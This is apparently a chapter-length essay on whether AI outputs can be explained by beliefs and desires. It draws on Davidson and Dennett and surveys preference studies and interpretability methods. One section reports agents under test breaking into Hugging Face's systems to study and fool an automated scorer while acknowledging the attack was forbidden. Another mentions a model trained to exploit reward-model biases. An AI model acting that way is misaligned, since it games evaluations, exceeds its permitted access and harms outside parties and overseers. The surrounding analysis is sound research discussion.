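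Another experiment avoids this problem by keeping the task the same and adding a sentence before it. One sentence promised a $1,000 reward for success. Another said that the task was probably too difficult and that there was no point in trying hard. Discouraging sentences lowered the ratings and made answers shorter and worse, and models mostly avoided a task when one of these sentences described it as futile. Encouraging sentences raised the ratings, but their effects on performance varied by model.

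The added sentences clearly caused these changes, but perhaps not by changing what the model wanted. A model trained to follow instructions could take "no point in trying hard" as permission to write less. The researchers changed the prompt and measured the output, so their results don't establish what happened in between. They accept this limit and claim only that models behave *as if* they have motivation.

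They also asked 162 people how motivated a typical human, or a typical AI system, would be to do 60 of the tasks. The models' ratings correlated at 0.47 with what people expected of humans and at 0.39 with what they expected of AI. For example, people thought that humans would be highly motivated to volunteer at an animal shelter and that AI systems would not, and the models' own ratings were high. A language model can't do this work, so it is hard to see what disposition the rating could describe. More likely, the models were repeating how people write about volunteering.

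### Fitting utilities to choices

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, set aside what models say about their motivation and asked whether their choices fit together. They presented 23 models with pairs from a list of 500 outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property", and asked which the model would prefer. They repeated the questions with the options in both orders, which gave a probability for each choice. They then looked for numbers, called utilities, that would reproduce these probabilities. In their formula, each outcome has an average utility μ and a variance σ², which measures how much its utility fluctuates:

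P(x preferred to y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

The function Φ turns the result into a probability. It gives 0.5 for 0 and about 0.84 for 1. If the parrot has an average utility of 1, the property right has 0, and each has a variance of 0.5, the model should choose the parrot about 84 per cent of the time.

The larger the model, the better such utilities predicted its choices. In the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent of triples of options formed cycles, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x. Choosing at random would produce cycles in a quarter of triples, because two of the eight possible sets of answers are cycles.

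Two further experiments come closer to explaining a choice by a belief and a desire. In one, Mazeika and colleagues wrote 20 scenarios, each with two starting situations, two outcomes, and a probability of each start leading to each outcome. In larger models, the utility of a starting situation more closely matched the average utility of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The match disappeared when the researchers used unrealistic probabilities. So the models seem to value some situations for what they are likely to lead to, which requires something like a belief about consequences. In the other experiment, the models answered open questions, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time.

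All this suggests that the models have fairly orderly inferred preferences. The evidence for an internal goal state is that probes could predict an outcome's utility from the model's activations, and in large models these predictions matched the model's choices almost as well as the fitted utilities did. But a model trained on human writing presumably also represents how good or bad people would think an outcome is. That representation would be a belief about people, and a probe could use it to predict the model's choices just as well. A belief differs from a desire in its direction of fit, which a probe that only reads activations can't detect.

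The researchers also altered a model so that its preferences resembled those of a simulated citizens' assembly, and the change carried over to new scenarios. As with Slocum and colleagues' implanted facts, researchers can change a model's behavior in this way without knowing which state is responsible for it.

A version of the Othello network experiment for goals would have to find an internal state, change it without changing the model's beliefs, and show that the model then worked toward a different outcome using whatever means were available. Anthropic's Golden Gate Bridge experiment did part of this, but the altered model brought up the bridge whatever the topic. That is more like the man in Quinn's example, who turns on radios for no further purpose, than like someone with a plan.

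### Preferences that depend on the question

If a model always picks the first option, averaging over the two orders of presentation will make it look indifferent between the options, even though it makes a definite choice each time. In *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), models chose which of two patients should receive a kidney. Describing the patients in the opposite order changed a Claude 3.5 model's choice of patient in 36 per cent of cases, but DeepSeek-R1's in only 7 per cent.

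The preferences that models seem to express also depend on other details of the question. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) describes models that evaluated job applicants' cover letters. Their apparent cultural preferences changed with the number of points on the rating scale, and with whether the prompt cast the model as a hiring manager, a job applicant or a career coach. A change of role might reasonably change what someone looks for in a letter, but a change in the number of points on the scale is harder to see as a reason to do so. *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* (2026) compares 50 ways of asking models to choose between items such as numbers, names and cities. The wording strengthened or suppressed particular preferences by more than chance could explain.

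Mazeika and colleagues' utilities treat inconsistency as noise around one underlying order. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) tests this kind of assumption. Suppose a model prefers A to B 80 per cent of the time and B to C 70 per cent of the time. If it has a single ranking and the same kind of noise affects every option, it should prefer A to C at least 80 per cent of the time. If it does so only 60 per cent of the time, the assumption is wrong, even though there is no cycle. Every model tested had significant violations of this sort on every set of choices. (The result counts less directly against Mazeika and colleagues' own formula, which allows some options to be noisier than others and can therefore produce some of these violations itself.)

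The causal account doesn't require a single ranking of desires. Alice wanted both to send e-mail and to see her assistant, and she could go to her office for one of these reasons without ranking everything she wanted. Several orderings might reflect several desires, with the question determining which is active. The order effects are a bigger problem for explaining outputs by desires. If a model gives the kidney to the younger patient, but would have given it to the older one had his description come first, then "it preferred to save the younger patient" doesn't explain its choice, and to that extent the model didn't choose for a reason, even though something caused the choice.

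### Agents whose goals are in a file

An investigator may not need to infer a language-model agent's goal from its choices, because the goal can be stored as text. In *AI Wellbeing*, Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini discuss agents in a simulated town called Smallville. Each has a written backstory and a growing file of memories, and a program sends selected passages from these to a language model, which writes the agent's plans. One agent's backstory included the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party. The agent invited the other residents, asked them what they would like to do there, and used their answers in its plans. The goal explains how these conversations are related.

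According to Jerry Fodor, a theory posits beliefs and desires if it posits states that meet three conditions: they have contents that can be evaluated, for example as true or false; they have causal powers; and the generalisations of everyday psychology are largely true of them. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that the sentences in the agents' files qualify. An English sentence has content, its presence in the file affects what the agent does, and we can predict the agent's behaviour by assuming it will do what it believes will achieve its goals.

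These written goals also meet several requirements of the causal account that are hard to test in a bare network. An experimenter can delete the sentence about the party, leave the rest of the file unchanged, and see whether the invitations stop. The goal also has a desire's direction of fit, because when there is no party, the agent organises one rather than deleting the goal.

The objection is that a sentence in the file has no effect until a neural network reads it. In the Smallville agents, the language model also rates how important each memory is and determines which are relevant. An explanation that cites two sentences from the file therefore leaves out why the network selected those two and what it did with them. The bank agent's file could contain an admirable goal and an accurate note about missed payments, but if the network responds to Ruth's postcode, neither might have caused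 the refusal.

Another problem concerns Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's suggestion that an agent desires P when its file contains a sentence of the form "You desire that P". That sentence is a description, which is true or false, and the network might use it as information about a character and write what such a character would do. If so, the network has something like a belief about the character's desire, and its tendency to continue the story motivates the output. This tendency may or may not amount to a desire of the network's own.

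A defender can reply that the explanation concerns the agent, not the network. The loan officer wants to avoid losses even though her neurons don't, and her reasons may depend on processes that are not themselves reasons. This seems right, since the causal account doesn't require each component of an agent to have its own desires. But it does require the agent's desire to produce the action in the right way, and the reply is weaker here because the steps from the sentence in the file to the plan occur inside the network. Changing the file can provide some evidence. If the agent changes its plans sensibly when someone rewrites the goal, or when a new note says that the hall is unavailable, its written goals and beliefs are probably guiding it. If the plans stay the same, the sentences in the file weren't guiding them.

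### Why OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Early coverage, such as The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, reported that the motive was to steal solutions to the test. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, then examined about 1,300 records of the agents' actions and written reasoning. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that the agents seemed mainly to want to find out how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it.

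This is an ordinary reason explanation, and the investigators faced the same problem as someone asking why Alice went to her office. They had AI agents label the apparent motives of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. Ninety-seven showed an interest in the scorer and 89 in finding solutions or records of earlier attempts, so at least 86 showed both. The labelling agents also assigned each agent a primary motive, which was the scorer for about 60 per cent and solutions or records for about 30 per cent. METR cautions that the two were often hard to tell apart.

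The stronger evidence is that, within hours of making contact with one another, the agents had worked out how to produce the expected answer to any of their tasks. An agent that wanted only the answer would have had no further use for Hugging Face. But the agents believed that the scorer would check whether they had used the intended method and fail them if they had not. Many were also confident that their task had no legitimate solution. Given these beliefs, an agent that wanted a passing score had a reason to study the scorer. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had not implemented the check, so a false belief helps to explain the attack.

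Both motives may also come from a desire to pass. Either information about the scorer or a record of someone else's attempt could help an agent do that, so agents with the same desire could differ in what they thought was stopping them. The evidence from individual agents is mixed. One of the attack's main coordinators wrote that it might find earlier agents' hidden records for its own task, which fits the rival motive better. Others had no clear idea how the attack would help and hoped to find something useful.

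The agents can't have been moved by a desire to follow the prompt, which told them to use only the intended method. Many acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was out of bounds. One wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it," and carried on. A desire to pass doesn't explain everything they did either, because some agents ran experiments that were likely to make them fail their own tasks, to get information for the others. One researcher told METR that agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain this behaviour, but the investigation didn't cover its origins.

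METR had no time to check the labels carefully. The model that assigned them, GPT-5.6 Sol, also ran about 5 per cent of the agents in the attack, and METR found that it often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reviewing. More importantly for the causal account, the evidence consists of what the agents did and what they wrote while doing it. OpenAI had deactivated the main model after the incident, and METR could not query it. Readers discussing *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* on the forum LessWrong complained that the investigators apparently couldn't run experiments on the model. In such an experiment, the investigators could have told some copies exactly how the scorer worked, given others a legitimate solution, and compared how many of each still attacked Hugging Face.

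## Finding which internal states produced an output

METR could not experiment on the model behind the Hugging Face attack. Suppose the bank's engineers can experiment on their agent. They can rerun it on Ruth's file as often as they like, and they have found one internal state that represents her missed payments and another that represents her new job. On Davidson's account, an explanation of the refusal has to pick out the reason that caused it. In the loan officer's case, that reason was her wish to spare the bank a loss, not her grudge. Nobody can repeat the officer's decision with the grudge removed, but the engineers can run almost the same test on the network by changing one state, repeating the decision, and seeing whether the output changes.

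### Ablation, patching and steering

In an *ablation*, researchers run the model on an ordinary input, such as Ruth's file, and overwrite the activation of one part of the network as the model processes it. The part may be a neuron, a feature's direction, or an attention head, a component that moves information from one word's position to another's. The new value should carry no information about this input: researchers use zero, the part's average over many inputs, or its value on an unrelated input. Then they measure the output. A language model scores every possible next word, and researchers usually compare two of the scores. If "refuse" leads "approve" by 4 points before the ablation and by 1 point after it, the effect is 3 points.

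*Activation patching* uses two inputs. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) uses the example of "The manager", which a model should continue with "is", and "The managers", which needs "are". Researchers run the model on "The managers" and save the activation of one part of the model. They then run it on "The manager", replacing that part's activation with the saved one, and measure how far the scores move from "is" toward "are". In Ruth's case, the other input could be a copy of her file without the missed payments.

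In *steering*, researchers strengthen or weaken a feature by an amount they choose, often beyond any value it takes naturally, and see how the model's text changes. Anthropic's Golden Gate Bridge experiment used steering.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put all of these on one scale. Suppose a neuron has the value 5 when a model reads a true statement and 1 when it reads the matching false one. The midpoint is 3, and each value lies 2 away from it. For a "dose" λ, the researchers set the neuron to

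a(λ) = 3 + 2λ

A dose of 1 leaves the neuron at 5. A dose of 0 sets it to 3, which pushes the model toward neither verdict. A dose of −1 sets it to 1, which is patching, and doses below −1 amount to steering. Zero ablation sets the neuron to 0, a dose of −1.5, so although it sounds like mere removal, it would push this model further toward "false" than an actual false statement does.

Researchers use these procedures to test whether a component is necessary or sufficient for a behaviour. *Understanding AI from the Inside* calls a component necessary if the behaviour disappears without it, and sufficient if the behaviour occurs when only that component is active. Researchers test necessity by ablating the component. To test sufficiency, they patch it into a run on an input that lacks the relevant information and see whether the behaviour appears.

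### Three ways to add up to a refusal

Suppose the agent refuses whenever the contributions of its active features sum to more than 1.

In one version of Ruth's case, *missed payments* contributes 1.2 and *new job* contributes 1.1. If the engineers remove either feature, the other still exceeds 1 and the agent still refuses. Removing one feature at a time would therefore wrongly suggest that neither contributed to the refusal. Mueller compares such cases to a well-known example in which Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment. Either rock alone would have broken the bottle, but it would be odd to conclude that neither did. Philosophers call this overdetermination. Here "The reason was that she missed two payments" is misleading because it suggests that there was only one reason, when her new job was also enough for a refusal.

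Removing *missed payments* would also leave the output unchanged if *new job* had been a backup that contributed 0 until that feature was removed. The agent would then resemble Clouseau, who relied on his belief about the train but would otherwise have relied on his belief about the hotel. To distinguish a backup from a second reason, the engineers have to check what *new job* contributed in the original run.

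In another version, the contributions are 0.6 and 0.7. They sum to 1.3, and removing either feature stops the refusal. Each feature was necessary but not sufficient, so strictly speaking the reason was the combination. People would still often name just one, depending on the comparison they had in mind. If Ruth's brother is also new in his job and the bank approved him, her missed payments explain why it refused her instead of him. On Davidson's account, a belief and a desire combine in a similar way.

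Finally, suppose that fifty features contribute 0.03 each, for a total of 1.5. Removing one leaves 1.47. The engineers would have to remove seventeen to bring the total below 1, and any seventeen would do. Here the meaning of "the reason was" depends on what the features represent, which the arithmetic does not show. If all fifty carry the information that Ruth missed payments, the missed payments may well be the reason, and the engineers should remove that information from all fifty at once. If they represent fifty unrelated minor details, such as her postcode and the length of her surname, then no short statement of the reason is true.

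Trained networks provide something like each of these cases. *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) describes a language model with units that distinguish grammatical words, such as "the", from words with more content. Removing one such unit's output barely changed the model's predictions, but removing the whole direction for this distinction from the layer did 148 times as much damage as removing a random direction of the same size. This resembles the case of fifty features that share one content. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) provides a match for the case of 1.2 and 1.1. It constructs examples in which patching any single component produces a behaviour, but removing any single component leaves the behaviour in place.

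It is less clear how often large language models overdetermine their outputs. Mueller wrote in 2024 that no one had yet demonstrated overdetermination in these models, and that in many cases each cause contributes measurably, so researchers can find each one.

A small experiment in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) shows how hard it can be to tell which of the toy cases applies. Yavuz asked three small language models questions that need two steps, such as who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*. The main character is Simba, and the answer is Scar. For each question, Yavuz picked twelve neurons and set them to the values they have when the model reads the simpler question of who the main character is. The model then usually gave the intermediate answer, here "Simba". Doing the same with twelve random neurons never had this effect.

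Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group of twelve. On the Lion King question, changing only four of the neurons was enough to shift one model's answer. Across the three models, changing the full group shifted the answers to 28 questions, and for 17 of them, two subsets with no neuron in common could each shift the answer alone. These cases are like 1.2 and 1.1 when we explain the new answer, "Simba", because changing either subset is enough to produce it. They are more like 0.6 and 0.7 when we explain the original answer, "Scar", because changing either subset is enough to prevent it.

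Such pairs of subsets were common where the model only slightly preferred the right answer and less common where it was confident, although Yavuz chose the cutoff between slight preference and confidence after seeing some of the results. The finding fits the toy case, where there are many easy ways to bring a total of 1.05 below 1 but not a total of 3.

### Dallas, Texas, Austin

Interventions can test whether an internal state caused an output, but researchers first need a candidate to test. *Attribution* methods help find candidates by estimating how much each part of a network contributed to the output. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) reports the best-known results. It studies Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in 2024.

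*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) explains the method. The researchers trained 30 million new features to reproduce what the model's neurons do, and replaced the neurons with these features to make a *replacement model*. For a particular prompt, they corrected the replacement's errors and kept the pattern by which the original model moves information between words, so the corrected version gives exactly the original output. Each feature's input in this version is a sum of contributions from earlier features and from the words of the prompt, as in the toy case but over many layers. An *attribution graph* is a diagram of these contributions. Even for short prompts it can have millions of arrows, so the researchers keep the most influential part and group features with related meanings by hand.

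In one example, Claude completed a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas with "Austin". It might have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then that the capital of Texas is Austin, or it might have memorised a similar sentence. In the attribution graph, features for Dallas contributed to features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to favour "Austin".

A graph of a replacement model is only a hypothesis about Claude, so Lindsey and colleagues intervened on Claude itself. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features became weaker, and Claude named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, Claude gave answers that were not capitals. They also ran a similar prompt about Oakland to find Claude's features for California. When they replaced the Texas features in the Dallas prompt with these, Claude answered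 "Sacramento".

This swap is better evidence than a removal would have been, because damaging almost any part of a network can spoil an answer. After the swap, the network gave the answer that the new content supports, since someone who thinks the city is in California *should* say "Sacramento".

The graph also had a direct path from Dallas to Austin that didn't pass through Texas. Lindsey and colleagues found such parallel paths in almost every prompt they studied. So the step through Texas and a direct association between the two cities both helped produce the answer, but only the step through Texas looks like reasoning.

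Another case in the same paper involves both a goal and a habit. The researchers examined a version of Claude trained to satisfy the known biases of reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. One bias was to score recipes higher if they included chocolate, even where it doesn't belong. When asked for the best ingredient to put in a soup, the model answered "Chocolate". Features for the biases contributed only weakly to this answer, and general cooking features contributed more. Training seems to have also given the model a habit of mentioning chocolate. But when the researchers suppressed the bias features, the answer changed to "vegetables".

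In the toy case, the habit might contribute 0.9 and the goal 0.3. The sizes of the contributions suggest that the answer came from habit, but removing the goal changes the answer, which suggests that the model gave it in order to please. Davidson's requirement that the reason be the operative one doesn't determine how to divide the credit. The most accurate description is probably "mostly habit, but it would not have said so without the goal", and we describe people in similar ways.

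### Planning a rhyme

Lindsey and colleagues also gave Claude the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and asked for a rhyming second line. Claude wrote one that ended in "rabbit". It seems to have looked for a rhyme before starting that line, since features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break.

When the researchers suppressed the features for "rabbit", Claude wrote a line that led naturally to "habit". They also injected features for "rabbit" or "green" in 25 randomly chosen poems, and in 70 per cent of cases Claude ended the line with the injected word and rebuilt the rest of the line to suit. The same intervention at other positions had no effect on the last word. The planned word also affected earlier words in the line, such as "like", which set up a comparison with a rabbit.

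This experiment comes closer than the Golden Gate Bridge experiment to meeting the test for an internal goal. The altered state represented an outcome several words away, and the model found different means for different outcomes. But the injected plans were poor. After a first line that ended in "light", Claude with the "green" features wrote of a meadow's "verdant green", which doesn't rhyme. A poet who wanted a rhyme would have dropped that word, though Claude may have had no chance to because the researchers forced the features on. The experiment shows only that the planned word guides the line, not that Claude keeps to the plan because of the rhyme. Better evidence for that comes from the attribution graph, in which features for the rhyming sound activated the candidates "rabbit" and "habit".

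### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. They say their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of all the prompts they tried. The published examples come from that quarter, and even in those examples the graphs capture only a small part of what the model does.

Ameisen and colleagues describe several reasons for this. The replacement model is an imperfect copy. When they substituted one for a smaller test model without correcting its errors for each prompt, it predicted the same next word as the original in about half of their test cases, which excluded easy ones. The graphs include corrections for these errors, but the corrections are themselves unexplained. In the graph for a request for malicious software written in scrambled spelling, almost all of the nodes for the scrambled words were such corrections.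 The graphs also show only active features, although an output can depend on a feature being suppressed.

The gap that matters most for Ruth is that the graphs don't explain the model's attention, which determines which words it draws information from. When Claude answered a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph showed that information about option B led it to say "B", but not how Claude had identified 1945 as the correct year. If an agent reads forty pages about Ruth and focuses on two missed payments, that may be its most important step, and a graph of this type wouldn't explain it.

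Some of the limits have since moved. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, dispensed with replacement features and traced ordinary neurons, using a better way of estimating contributions. A *circuit* in their sense is a small part of a network that accounts for a behaviour, and two measures show how well it does so. To measure *faithfulness*, they ablate everything else and calculate how much of the behaviour survives:

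faithfulness = (score with only the circuit − score with nothing) / (score of the full model − score with nothing)

If the full model scores "are" 5 points above "is", and the gap is 1 point with everything ablated and 4.6 points with the circuit alone, then faithfulness is (4.6 − 1) / (5 − 1) = 0.9. *Completeness* is the same ratio with only the circuit ablated, so the ideal value is 0. In the Llama model tested, about 200 neurons were nearly perfect on both measures for subject-verb agreement. The model also had small groups of neurons for the steps from city to state to capital, and steering these neurons changed its answers.

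Together, the two measures would detect the overdetermined refusal. Suppose the score is 1 if the agent refuses and 0 if it doesn't. A "circuit" consisting only of *missed payments*, at 1.2, has perfect faithfulness because it is enough to produce the refusal. But its completeness is 1, the worst value in this case, because the agent still refuses without it. The engineers would then know to look for another cause.

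Other recent work makes tracing easier to use. *ADAG* (2026) automates grouping features and describing each group. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) presents a method that learns which components matter, and reports that the method ranked first on a public benchmark for locating circuits.

### Checking an interpretation against the network

A circuit is a list of parts and connections. Researchers use *causal abstraction* to test whether those parts carry out a certain line of thought. They write down a small causal model in terms people understand, such as *city → state → capital*, and match each of its variables to something in the network. Then they intervene on both. Setting the state to California in the small model gives "Sacramento", so changing the matching activations in the network should also give "Sacramento". *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) states the general condition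 that changing the network and then translating the result into the small model's terms should agree with translating first and then making the corresponding change in the small model.

In practice, researchers patch activations between many pairs of prompts and treat the accuracy of the small model's predictions as a graded measure (Asiaee 2026, *Certified Interventional Fidelity*). If the model correctly predicts the results of 92 out of 100 swaps, the score is 0.92. Davidson held that no strict laws connect mental terms with physical ones, so he would not have expected an interpretation in terms of beliefs to score perfectly.

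The variable need not correspond to a single neuron. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) describes a procedure that searches for a small set of directions on which the swaps work, and applies it to how a Llama model reasons about cyclic concepts, such as the days of the week. The paper concludes that the model uses ordinary base-10 addition, although a person might well have guessed that it counts around the cycle.

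An interpretation that is accurate on average can still be wrong about a particular case. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, therefore divide the inputs into a region where an interpretation predicts the results of the swaps well and a region where it does not. Suppose "The agent refuses people who miss payments" holds for 92 per cent of applicants but fails for nearly everyone with two current accounts. If Ruth has two, it does not explain what happened to her.

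The way researchers match variables to activations can also make an interpretation look better supported than it is. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* cites a finding by Sutter and colleagues that a successful test is weaker evidence under some ways of matching. For example, if researchers allow any matching, however complicated, the matching itself can perform the reasoning that they then credit to the network.

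### From a cause to a reason

It may be a mistake to call the missed payments the agent's reason for refusing, even if the engineers have traced the refusal to a feature labelled *missed payments* and removing that feature stops the refusal.

The removal may also have changed what other parts of the model did. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports experiments on factual recall in which knocking out one attention layer led another to increase its effect and partly make up for the loss. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found the same across model families and sizes, though the repair was imperfect. *The Hydra Effect* raises the question of which component is then responsible for the output, the one that has the effect in the intact network or the ones that compensate for its loss. On the causal account, it seems that whatever produced Ruth's refusal in the actual run explains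 it, and that a backup explains only what the agent would have done if that cause had been removed.

Ahmad and colleagues complicate this answer, because they found that parts which seemed to switch on after an ablation had been at work all along. They asked four language models whether simple statements were true. One or two neurons in each model carried slightly more than half of the verdict. Many later parts of the network pushed *against* the verdict, and as the researchers weakened those main neurons, the opposition weakened in proportion. If λ is the dose given to the main neurons, the contribution E of a later part follows a straight line:

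E(λ) = own + γλ

A part with an own value of 0.5 and a γ of −1.5 contributes −1 in the intact model, where λ is 1, so it opposes the verdict. At λ = 0 it contributes +0.5. An experimenter who compared only these two points might think that a backup had activated, when in fact a brake had been released. Of the 81 later parts that the main neurons could affect, 68 had a slope that was reliably different from zero, and 52 of these were brakes. Ablating *missed payments* could also release a brake, and the agent might then still refuse Ruth. That refusal would be poor evidence that her missed payments had no role in the original decision.

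The label may also fit the feature only loosely. One of Claude's "Texas" features responds to law and government in Texas, which made no difference to the question about Dallas but might to another. Ameisen and colleagues looked for a feature that means "say *during*" by collecting twelve prompts that Claude completes with that word. No feature was active for all twelve. Even with arithmetic, where they could check every case, they at first took a feature for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9 to be a feature for sums that end in 5. A slip of the same size would matter to Ruth. That she missed payments, that she is short of money, and that her file contains words common in debt collectors' letters are different considerations, and the last is hardly a consideration at all. (Even an accurate label names only a concept, which is not yet a belief or a desire.)

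An internal state can be a cause of an output, and be accurately labelled, without being part of the reason for it. In another of Yavuz's experiments, a small model chose between two cities as the capital of a country. Setting twelve chosen neurons to zero reduced its preference for the right answer by 27 per cent, while zeroing random neurons did almost nothing. By the usual standard, the twelve neurons were causes of the answer. But when Yavuz replaced their values with those they had on questions about *other* countries, the answer hardly changed. The neurons had nearly the same activation for every question. The model needed them to answer, much as the loan officer needed to be awake to refuse Ruth, though being awake was not part of her reason for refusing.

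A comparison with random neurons would not have exposed this, so the choice of control matters. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) argues that researchers should also test a component on examples they did not use to select it. It also argues that they should avoid tasks the model already fails, because ablation cannot make its performance visibly worse.

The engineers also can't simply link one cause to the next. Mueller takes an example from the philosopher Ned Hall, in which a boulder rolls toward a hiker, who ducks and survives. The boulder made him duck and ducking saved his life, but the boulder didn't save him. Suppose another applicant's missed payments led the agent to request his bank statements, which showed large savings, and the agent approved him. It would also have approved him if he had never missed a payment. There is a causal path from the missed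 payments to the approval, but nobody would call them a reason for it.

### A deviant route through the network

The climber's wish to be rid of the weight made him let go only by unnerving him, and a state in a network can cause an output in a similarly indirect way. Many networks contain a *normalisation* step, which rescales a layer's activations according to their overall size. A very strong feature, whatever it represents, therefore weakens all the others. The agent might refuse Ruth because its state for her missed payments is so strong that it suppresses the state for her twenty years as a good customer. The missed-payments state has the right content and favours the refusal, and removing it would change the decision. But an equally strong state for the colour of her letterhead would have had the same effect. Her missed payments were then not the agent's reason for refusing her, or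 at least not in the way they seem to be.

The test that causalists proposed for the climber also works here. The engineers can vary the circumstances and see whether the effect responds sensibly. For example, they might add a note to Ruth's file saying that the bank's computer lost the two payments. If the missed payments had influenced the agent as a reason, they should now lose most of their influence, although the agent still represents them. If they had influenced it by overwhelming other states, the note should make little difference.

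Experimenters can also create a deviant route. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse* mentions earlier work in which patching changed a model's behaviour through a direction that the model doesn't normally use. The usual checks of necessity and sufficiency failed to reveal this. Such an experiment shows that a state *can* produce the output, but engineers may wrongly conclude that it did so when the model ran without patching.

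### Testing for a belief and a desire together

The swap from Texas to California suggests how interventions could provide evidence about rational fit as well as causation. The small model in a causal abstraction can have any variables, including a belief and a desire. In the example of the cautious bank and the lender that relies on income from late fees, an agent that acted for reasons should respond to changes in its states as follows.

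| | It aims to avoid late payers | It aims to earn late fees |
|---|---|---|
| It represents that Ruth will pay late | Refuse | Approve |
| It represents that Ruth will pay on time | Approve | Refuse |

Removing a single feature could not establish this pattern, because the same belief-like state must lead to opposite outputs under different aims. If the agent refuses Ruth in both cells of the top row, then its state about late payment causes refusals whatever the agent's aim, and the refusal has a cause but not a primary reason. If all four results match the table's predictions, and the agent also responds sensibly to the note about the bank's computer, then the engineers have good evidence that the two states produced the refusal and that their effects depend on each other as those of a belief and a desire should.

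A few lines of ordinary code could satisfy the same table, so the table covers little of rational fit. For Davidson, whether an output is reasonable from the system's own point of view also depends on its other attitudes, which engineers hold fixed when they swap two states. They could extend the table to what the agent believes about money, promises and borrowers, and the code needed to satisfy it would become less ordinary with each addition. But well before the table was complete, they would be relying less on particular interventions than on whether the agent's conduct as a whole makes sense.

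## Reading a model as a rational agent without looking inside

According to Daniel Dennett, a system has beliefs and desires if we can usefully predict much of what it does by assuming that it has them. On this view, the bank's engineers could learn what their agent believes from its behavior alone, and Ruth could get a reason explanation even if nobody found a belief inside the network. That would be convenient, since most people who have to explain an AI system's output can't experiment on its activations.

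### Three stances toward a chess computer

Dennett describes three stances, or strategies for predicting what something will do. From the *physical stance*, we apply the laws of physics to what we know about the thing's physical make-up. This works in principle for everything, but with a chess computer it would mean following the electrons through the circuits. From the *design stance*, we ignore what the thing is made of and assume that its parts do their jobs. We can predict what a chainsaw will do from a diagram of its moving parts, and a very patient person could predict a chess computer's moves by reading its code.

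When we take the *intentional stance*, we treat a system as a rational agent. We work out what it ought to believe and want, and predict that it will do what makes sense given both. For example, we assume that a chess computer wants to win and knows the rules and the position. A player who ranks its 20 or 30 legal moves from wisest to most foolish can expect it to choose one of the top four or so. If it moves its knight, she can explain the move in the same terms, by saying that it wanted to win and that this move offered the best chance.

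The prediction is quick, but it depends on the computer playing sensibly. If a bug makes the program give away its queen, the player needs the design stance to explain why. The intentional stance has no advantage with an alarm clock, because the clock's design is already easy to understand.

Dennett sees little point in asking whether the computer has beliefs literally or only metaphorically. On his view, beliefs are patterns that we pick out much as we pick out a face in a grainy photograph. Davidson's account requires that a belief and a desire caused the computer's move, and we can't establish that by taking Dennett's stance.

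### A parole score and a husky in the snow

Zerilli uses the intentional stance to defend *post hoc explanation tools*, which explain an output after a trained model has produced it, usually with a simplified version of that model. Critics complain that these explanations are incomplete and often unfaithful to how the network computes its output. Zerilli replies that this needn't matter to someone assessing whether a decision was justified. He argues that in many cases the explanation need only be brief, like explanations in terms of beliefs and desires, and predict the system's behaviour.

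He imagines a council that bans tall buildings. The council could publish scans of every member's brain during the debate, but a resident would learn much more from hearing that it wants to protect the area's parks and believes the ban will do so. She could then argue that the ban won't protect the parks, or that housing matters more.

His main example is a neural network that scores prisoners who are up for parole. One such network has 80 inputs and three hidden layers of 10, 40 and 4 neurons. The prisoner's record supplies some of its "beliefs", and the others are generalisations it learned in training. Zerilli gives three crude examples:

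- If the offence's seriousness is above 8 and the prisoner is over 21, the risk is high. Otherwise it is low.
- If the number of past episodes is above some limit, the risk is high. Otherwise it is low.
- If the prisoner has behaved well, the risk is low. Otherwise it is high.

Suppose these are all the tool's beliefs, and a well-behaved 18-year-old first offender has committed an offence of seriousness 7. The first rule gives low risk because 7 is not above 8 and 18 is not above 21. The second gives low risk because he has no earlier offences, and the third because he has behaved well. We can therefore predict a low score without knowing any of the network's weights.

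The case is easy because the rules agree. If the same prisoner had behaved badly, the third rule would give high risk and the others low, and nothing in the list determines which prevails. An explanation that covered such conflicts would need weights or an order of priority, and would soon be less brief. Still, a few facts sometimes go a long way. Zerilli cites a study by Julia Dressel and Hany Farid of a risk tool that used 137 variables, apparently without a neural network. They found that an offender's age and number of previous convictions were enough to predict reoffending about as accurately as the tool did. (Zerilli takes the study to show that these two facts predict the tool's own scores, which is a different claim.)

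Knowing such rules can also be enough to challenge a decision. If a tool treats a prisoner's Hispanic heritage as a sign of criminality, his lawyer can contest the score without finding out which layer of the model is responsible.

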